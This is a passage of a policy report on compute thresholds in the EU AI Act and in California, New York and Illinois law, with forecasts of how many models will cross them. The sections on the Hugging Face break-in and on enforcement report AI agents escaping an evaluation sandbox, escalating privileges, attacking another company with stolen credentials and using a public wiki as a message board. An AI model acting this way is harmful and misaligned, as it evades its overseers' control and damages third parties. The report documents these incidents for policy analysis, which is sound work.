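The rule on synthetic data can determine whether a developer near the threshold must notify. Suppose a developer spends 8.5 x 10^24 operations on training and uses a model with 100 billion parameters to generate ten trillion tokens of private training text. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 x 10^24 in total, which brings the count to 1.05 x 10^25, so the developer must notify. If the same text were publicly accessible, the developer could leave out the operations used to generate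 it, and the count would stay at 8.5 x 10^24. The Commission allows this because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text, but it means that two equally capable models can fall on different sides of the threshold.

The exclusion for teacher models matters more. If a student model learned from a teacher trained with 10^26 operations, the student's developer would count only the operations used to train the student and to produce private examples with the teacher. Counting the teacher's full training would also cause problems, because a small company using a rival's model often can't know the figure. But excluding it makes distillation a lawful way to build a strong model below 10^25, and leaves designation as the only backstop.

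### The one-third rule

Many companies take someone else's model and continue training it on their own data. The Commission considers such a company to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

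Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 x 10^25 operations, so the one-third threshold is roughly 1.3 x 10^25. Suppose two companies each update all 405 billion of the model's parameters, which takes about 2.4 x 10^12 operations per token.

A hospital software company trains the model on 500 billion tokens of medical text. This takes 1.2 x 10^24 operations, about 3% of the original training compute. The company doesn't become a provider, and none of the duties for general-purpose models pass to it. It may still have duties under other parts of the Act for the medical product it builds.

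The other company uses six trillion tokens to improve the model's coding and its command of European languages. That takes 1.5 x 10^25 operations, or 38% of the compute used to train the original, and costs about $20 million in chip time at $2 per H100-hour. The company becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original presents systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too. The company has to notify the Commission and meet all the duties in the right-hand column of the table, although its documentation and copyright duties only cover what it changed.

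If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 x 10^24 operations when the original presents systemic risk and 3.3 x 10^22 otherwise. For any original above 10^25 operations, this is stricter than the normal rule. If Meta had kept Llama's figures secret and nobody could estimate them, a modifier training on two trillion tokens would have used 4.9 x 10^24 operations and become a provider, with only 13% of the original's compute.

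There also seems to be a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 x 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 x 10^24. The total is 1.1 x 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original training, so the second company isn't a provider under the indicative one-third rule. The original developer had no part in the extra training, so neither company has to notify the Commission. If the second company added 3.5 x 10^24 instead, it would be a provider, would have to count the original training as well, and would exceed 10^25. The Commission could presumably still act in the first case, since it describes one-third as an indication and promises to look at the facts of each case.

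In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet the criterion, which it described as mainly forward-looking. It chose a fraction over a fixed number of operations to treat companies modifying small and large models equally. Training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more operations, so a fixed number would have applied to modifiers of large models first.

### How the number can change

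The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, an instrument that lets it amend specified details of EU legislation. Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt such acts when they are necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art.

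Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but it does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because larger training runs become affordable and the most advanced models then use more operations. As Ansari notes, the Act contains no formula for automatic adjustment.

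In an external study that the Joint Research Centre published in 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that the threshold should pick out the top 10 to 20 models for scrutiny, and that 10^25 would catch too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their main practical concern was the regulator's capacity, because each assessment requires expert staff.

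They also considered setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, an option Heim and Koessler mention, but worried that the biggest developers could influence it by choosing what to disclose. They preferred regular reviews with published guidance on how the threshold was likely to change, since a training run lasts two to six months and a company shouldn't find that the rule has changed halfway through. A delegated act is hard to fit into that schedule because the period for objections alone can last as long as the interval between two reviews.

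The study doesn't represent the Commission's position, and later evidence has weakened its recommendation. Erben and colleagues assumed that the compute behind frontier models would keep growing four- to five-fold a year. A threshold of 10^25 that had grown fourfold a year since the Act came into force in August 2024 would reach about 2.5 x 10^26 in December 2026. But raising the threshold even to 10^26 would have removed the presumption from most of Anthropic's 2026 models and left the Commission to designate them one at a time. Erben and colleagues did warn that compute thresholds would work badly if algorithms improved faster than training runs grew, and admitted that nobody could measure this well at the frontier.

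### The position in December 2026

Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act, which covers amendments up to 27 July 2026, shows no changes to Article 51 or 52. The Commission doesn't appear to have proposed a new figure since then.

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly concern other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the main changes. Most rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026.

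Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but no such list seems to be public, so it is harder to tell which companies have notified the Commission. The signatures on the code of practice are a poor substitute, since signing isn't the same as notifying. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

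The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, a duty that applies to every general-purpose model regardless of the 10^25 threshold. The other asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, which are much closer to the extra duties for systemic risk. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but an agency report on cash.ch,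 *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, reports that it sought information from OpenAI and Anthropic after both admitted that their models had attacked other companies' systems during tests.

The duty to report serious incidents has also had its first public test. Cornelißen (2026) recounts in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that OpenAI filed a report after its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission confirmed the report on 7 September but wouldn't say when it had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The EU's cybersecurity agency was by then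 testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The known steps up to that point were requests, tests and warnings, and no fine, recall or designation of a model below the threshold had come to light.

### The burden on European developers

The Act applies equally to American, Chinese and European companies that sell in the EU, so the complaint that it disadvantages European developers is about their size and money. Erben and colleagues argue that a threshold covering many models could slow innovation and keep smaller developers and research institutions out of the market, which would affect Europe's own AI industry. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* objects to the sudden jump in duties at 10^25.

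The figures partly support the complaint. Performing 10^25 operations costs roughly $14 million in chip time, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it is proportionally larger for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it is 30%.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that developers can challenge the presumption, and this defense has become stronger with time. The Commission has said that the level of "high-impact capabilities" isn't fixed and will change as models improve. A model trained with 2 x 10^25 operations might have been among the best in 2024. If it is clearly behind the frontier in late 2026, its developer has a good argument for leaving the category.

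A company that uses its right to contest still has to collect the evidence, carry out the extra duties in the meantime and wait for a decision with no fixed date. This is much easier for a large developer than for a start-up. The Commission has promised particular consideration for companies releasing their first model with systemic risk, but hasn't defined what that means in practice. A published decision accepting one company's arguments would help others more, because they could see what evidence was enough.

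The one-third rule probably helps European business more than the right to contest does, since it spares most companies that adapt an existing model from the duties. Those duties then fall mainly on the few European developers that train large models of their own. Mistral, the best known of them, signed the code of practice. That suggests it thought the duties were manageable, though it also had another reason to sign, since companies that don't can expect closer questioning.

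## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so binding American rules for the most capable models have come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law. California and New York kept the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations and added a second test, measured in dollars. The dollar test largely determines which companies face the heavier duties, and legislators have changed it more than the compute threshold.

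### SB 1047 and its two conditions

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

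The cost condition was presumably meant to reassure start-ups, but it would also have changed the compute threshold's effect over time. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million with 16-bit numbers, so a developer who crossed the compute threshold would also have met the cost condition. With 8-bit numbers, the same run costs about $69 million, and the bill wouldn't have covered it. A developer using 8-bit numbers could have used about 1.4 x 10^26 operations before spending $100 million.

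Cheaper chips would have widened the gap. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the 16-bit run would fall below $100 million after about a year, and after four years $100 million would buy about 2.7 x 10^26 operations. The bill's effective threshold would therefore have risen without an amendment. That suits a legislature that wants to cover only the most expensive projects, but not one worried about dangerous abilities, which take fewer operations as algorithms improve.

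To correct this, a state agency would have needed the power to change both the compute thresholds and the dollar amounts, but the bill gave it only the first. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, part of an online archive of AI legislation, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation from January 2027. If it missed the date, the original definition would have stayed in force until it acted. The bill fixed the dollar amounts, apart from a yearly rise for inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, the bill would not have covered models that cost less than $100 million to train.

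A separate rule applied to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 x 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and took on the duties for it. Below that level, the original developer remained responsible for foreseeable risks from modified versions.

SB 1047's threshold of 3 x 10^25 operations is close to the EU's later one-third rule for a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, but the two rules diverge for larger models. A company modifying a model trained with 10^27 operations would normally need about 3.3 x 10^26 operations to become a provider in the EU, eleven times as many as under SB 1047. SB 1047's dollar condition would rarely have mattered at 2024 prices, since 3 x 10^25 operations cost around $42 million.

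### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his warning that a framework limited to the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even basic uses of a large model.

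These two complaints call for opposite remedies. A law would need to cover more small models if they can be just as dangerous, but fewer uses if large models often do harmless work. The veto did neither and left California with no rule for any of these models. Still, the complaint about harmless uses was stronger against SB 1047, which could have stopped a release, than against the 2023 executive order.

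### The 2025 expert report on thresholds

Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to propose something better: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Their working group published its final advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that legislators decide what a rule is for before choosing the measure. A threshold for disclosure needn't be the same as one for outside testing or incident reports. The report also recommends having a way to update the number and to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

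The chapter on scope compares thresholds based on the company, the cost of training, the model's performance and its effects in use. It rates training compute as the most attractive of the cost measures but recommends combining it with others for most purposes. It questions generic tests of company size because a small firm can build a powerful model. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, a law-firm summary, identifies benchmark results and the number of commercial users as the main additions to compute.

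The report contains a good illustration of the problem, apparently by accident. It names eight models as examples of the frontier in March 2025, and at least three of them were nowhere near 10^26 operations:

- Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives 6.3 x 10^24.
- DeepSeek's R1 comes to roughly 4 x 10^24, including its unusually large share of post-training.
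- Alibaba's QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, so its developer would have needed about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model, used 15.6 trillion.

A law that defined frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations would have excluded all three when it passed, which is a serious defect if the aim is to monitor every developer working near the frontier.

### SB 53

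Wiener's second bill, Senate Bill 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, regardless of cost. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A foundation model trained with 9 x 10^25 operations in pre-training and 2 x 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 x 10^26.

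A company that modifies someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses, or plans to use, enough compute of its own to meet the threshold. This is simpler and much more lenient than the EU's one-third rule. A developer could add 9 x 10^25 operations to another company's model, more than twice the total used to train Llama 3.1 405B, without taking on any duty.

The dollar test now applies to the company. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to National Law Review's summary, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its models and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours in an emergency. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic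 risk, and send the state a risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, are also aimed at large developers.

Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and most start-ups will be under $500 million. But risk depends more on what a company builds than on its sales. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, without needing a safety framework. If it then earned $600 million in its first year of selling access, the heavier duties would begin the year after. The working group's doubts about company-size tests apply here, although SB 53 uses revenue only to distinguish between developers who have already crossed the compute threshold.

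An earlier draft of the bill let the Attorney General revise the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the law could keep up with the technology, according to the California Assembly's analysis of that draft. By September 2025 the bill no longer included this power. Assembly staff listed the removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns (California Assembly, 2025). The others included raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, and excluding models below the compute threshold.

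Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It recommends changes to the legislature but cannot make them itself. The department has to consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* notes that few models met the definition when the bill passed, but many more were expected to meet it soon. Legislators therefore had some reason to think the law would come to cover more models without being amended.

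They also admitted that it might not. According to the findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and the state may then need more legislation. Newsom, who signed SB 53, had made a similar argument against SB 1047. He could accept a similar compute threshold in SB 53 largely because the duties were lighter. SB 53 doesn't bar a developer from releasing a model that does badly in the developer's own tests.

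*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so many of these models might still have exceeded it if Anthropic's figure left reinforcement learning out. The figure includes it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. If so, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not be frontier models under California law.

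Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough and its revenue is far above $500 million. A commenter on the post, Vladimir Nesov, thinks the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, and most types of incident it covers are reportable only if a frontier model causes them. A large developer can therefore release a very capable model below the threshold without taking on any duties specific to that model.

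### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. That version resembled SB 1047. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and it covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on training such models. It prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

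It also partly addressed distillation, the main loophole in both the EU's rules and California's. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per H100-hour, that is about 3.6 x 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the main threshold. An enforcer would still have had to show which model the student had learned from, which is difficult when the student's developer has an incentive not to disclose it.

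Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53. They replaced the spending test with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, removed the ban on risky releases and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

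| Law | Compute threshold | Test in dollars | Provision for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, or 3 x 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | State agency could reset the compute thresholds from 2027 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Yearly recommendations to the legislature |
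| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Yearly reports from the new state office |

The remaining differences between California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mostly practical. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives 15 days. A company operating in both states will probably organise its reporting around the shorter deadline. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious risks, whereas CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act.

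Illinois has since passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. When the California working group published its report in June 2025, bills pending in Illinois and New York also included yearly outside audits. California's SB 1047 had included such audits, but it was vetoed, and legislators later removed them from SB 53 when they narrowed that bill.

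The similarity between these laws makes compliance easier for developers, which was part of the reason New York amended its law. They also share a definition, so if the threshold of 10^26 operations no longer identifies the leading models, California's and New York's laws will have the same gap, and each legislature will have to fix its own.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The first major test of SB 53 came in July 2026, and the law did not require a report. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

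According to KQED, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider privileges and moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then entered Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model among those involved. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) later described how the agents had communicated and worked together.

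Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's own tests, and was therefore the first to tell the public. California's reporting system played no part in that disclosure. Even a report under SB 53 would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services and would not automatically have been made public.

According to McCandlish, California's November 2026 safety report found that relying on a threshold of 10^26 operations kept incidents such as this one out of scope. The threshold can certainly have that effect, because SB 53 makes loss of control reportable only when it involves a frontier model. An escape by a model trained with 8 x 10^25 operations isn't covered, whichever company built it. OpenAI hasn't published training totals that would show which side of the threshold its models fell on.

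KQED concludes that SB 53 didn't require a report on the Hugging Face incident, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI was running an evaluation. Under the law, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it amounts to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count even without any injury, but not when it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

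Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have been enough to make the break-in reportable, and changing the definition of an incident would have been enough only if the models were above 10^26. California needs to change both to make this kind of event reliably reportable. By contrast, the EU's duty to report serious incidents doesn't always depend on death or injury, and OpenAI filed a report there about its agents' use of an Austrian wiki.

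### California's proposed remedy

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents working alone or together to defeat companies' security, and attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the request as a change of heart because it included the emergency shutdown requirement from the bill he had vetoed. Newsom also asked how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable.

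The Government Operations Agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, after consulting the state's emergency office and four outside experts. As Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the proposal would require developers to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

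The agency also recommends binding safety standards, continuing oversight by state-licensed independent evaluators, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Its other proposals include a surcharge on audit fees and a possible cap on the compute that companies devote to automated AI research. Together, these measures are much stricter than anything in SB 53, and in some respects stricter than SB 1047.

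Heavier duties make it more important to decide whom they cover, and public descriptions of the plan differ on this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "Baseline standards for all AI developers", while Wiblin describes minimum standards for every large frontier company. The first version, applied literally, would cover a three-person start-up. The second needs a definition of "large frontier", and if the legislature reuses SB 53's definition, the new duties may not apply to many of the models that prompted the plan.

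The law could attach the duties to the company instead of each model. Once a developer qualified as large, it would have to report any dangerous loss of control, including by a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That would cover smaller models from OpenAI or Anthropic without burdening small developers. It would still not cover a small company whose unusually efficient model escaped, a possibility raised in SB 53's findings.

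*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, argues that early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It favours using SB 53 to gather evidence, strengthening the rules as that evidence comes in, and ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On that view, a reporting law should capture events like the July break-in, so the definitions failed to serve one of their main purposes. Some of the report's contributors now work at AI companies, including Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 state report and has become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

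None of the November proposals is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers. According to Wiblin, an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only simple majorities and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

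The same calendar applies to the Department of Technology's yearly advice on definitions. If the department recommends a different threshold by 1 January 2027 and the legislature adopts it through the ordinary legislative process that year, developers would first have to follow it in 2028. The earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the state's definition of a large developer without a new law.

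## How many models cross a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold stays the same while AI budgets grow and chips get cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross it each year. In March 2024, Clark estimated that the computing for a training run cost about $10.4 million at 10^25 operations and $104 million at 10^26, including an allowance for failed runs. Very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral in France. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the Act.

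### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Clark gave no figure for "far more". Kumar and Manning (2025) supplied one in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They project how much computation all AI training will use each year, assuming the total grows about 4.1-fold annually. They then divide that total among models of different sizes, based on the pattern of earlier years, and count the models above each threshold.

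For the second step, suppose a year's training adds up to 10^27 operations, and a fifth of it goes into runs of about 2 x 10^25 each. That makes ten such models. As the total grows, the largest runs get larger, and sizes that only the leading developers once reached become common among the rest. Each year therefore adds more new models above a fixed threshold than the year before.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method. Epoch first calculates the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, that size grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then uses the distribution of model sizes from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how far other models fall below the largest, and assumes that the yearly number of notable models grows by 18%.

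| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2028 | About 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch's brackets show its conservative and aggressive scenarios. Spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion by 2030 in the aggressive one. Interpolating Epoch's median gives roughly 140 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is near the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

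Epoch's figures are probably low for models well behind the frontier, because Epoch counts only notable models, such as those that set a record or had many users. It knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations but classed only 156 as notable. It also counts training runs instead of products, so DeepSeek's R1 and the V3 model it was built on count as one. This is close to the European Commission's approach, but a regulator that counted every released variant would have a much longer list.

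Raising the threshold tenfold delays models from crossing it only briefly. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they grow tenfold in about 17 months. In Epoch's median forecast, models above 10^27 appear about a year after those above 10^26, and more than 100 exist by 2030.

### What Epoch has counted so far

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that it believes took more than 10^25 operations to train. The published version, which covers releases up to mid-2025, lists 33 such models, plus another 22 that Epoch thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 x 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 x 10^26) have estimates above 10^26.

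The list came a little over two years after the release of GPT-4, so about 14 models a year had crossed 10^25. Reaching the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range by the end of 2028 would take 70 more models in three and a half years, or 20 a year, a modest acceleration that looks likely. Reaching the top would take 78 a year, more than five times the earlier pace.

Clark's prediction has held up less clearly. The 33 models over the threshold so far come from only 12 developers, some of which may not sell their models in Europe. Mistral is the only one based in the EU. Clark's guess about Mistral was apparently right, but only narrowly, since Epoch estimates Mistral Large's training compute at 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP.

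Most of these figures are estimates. Epoch describes nine of the 33 as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. The high-precision ones mostly come from published parameter and token counts, or from known hardware and training times. One of them, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch listed it. Epoch gives no number for eight of the speculative ones. It includes OpenAI's o1, for example, because o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and because OpenAI had enough chips.

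For many of the others, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores and compute of models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the scores of the model being estimated. When Epoch tested the method by hiding the compute of known models and estimating it, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 x 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 x 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. If the estimates for the 14 low-precision models were too high by a factor of 2.2, eight of those models would be at or below 10^25.

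Estimating compute from scores also tends to overestimate the training runs of developers with unusually good methods, because they get high scores from little compute. Epoch tries to limit this bias by fitting the curve only to relatively efficient models, but the bias seems to remain for Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26 FLOP, so one of its two models above 10^26 is doubtful.

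Compute estimates can also be too low. Epoch AI notes that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers now put significant compute into synthetic data and reinforcement learning. An estimate based only on parameters and pre-training tokens omits this additional compute, so it could place a model below a threshold that the model exceeds once all legally counted compute is included.

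### Why the largest runs have fallen behind the trend

Epoch AI predicted that about ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. It is hard to tell whether that happened, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret. But the largest known training runs have grown more slowly than the trend of fivefold growth a year. At that rate, the record would have reached 2.3 x 10^27 by February 2026, a year after Grok 3. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 x 10^26.

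A shortage of chips explains part of the gap. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. OpenAI would have had to use roughly half of its chips for three months while customers were waiting to use its models. Reinforcement learning and better training recipes offered similar gains with far less compute. Josh You didn't expect a pre-training run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

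The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in total capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and a more recent figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from November 2026, is 2.6-fold over a year. Over three years, growth of 4.1-fold a year multiplies the total by 69, while 2.6-fold multiplies it by 18. Training compute could grow faster than capacity if companies gave training a larger share of their chips. But if capacity growth stays near 2.6-fold a year, the lower half of Kumar and Manning's range is more likely than the upper half.

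This slows the rise in the count but doesn't stop it, because most of the models that will cross a fixed threshold by 2028 come from companies a few years behind the record-breaking runs. Whether those companies cross it depends mainly on the price of 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

### The falling price of 10^25 operations

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. The periods differ, but the figures are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets explain around three quarters of the growth in compute, and cheaper computing explains the rest.

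The 49% figure comes from an analysis that Epoch AI published in August 2026. For each quarter, Epoch divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. At 49% a year, the performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, compared with the 2.1 years that Heim and Koessler cited.

At $2 per H100-hour and with 16-bit numbers, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. Three years of 49% annual improvement cut the price by a factor of 1.49^3, or 3.3, to about $4.2 million. The table also uses both ends of Epoch's 90% interval.

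| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | 10^25 operations after three years | 10^26 operations after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | $5.5 million | $55 million |
| 49% | $4.2 million | $42 million |
| 66% | $3.0 million | $30 million |

A start-up that could barely afford one training run above the EU's threshold could pay for three with the same money three years later. Many companies that can't spend $100 million on a run would also be able to reach the 10^26 threshold.

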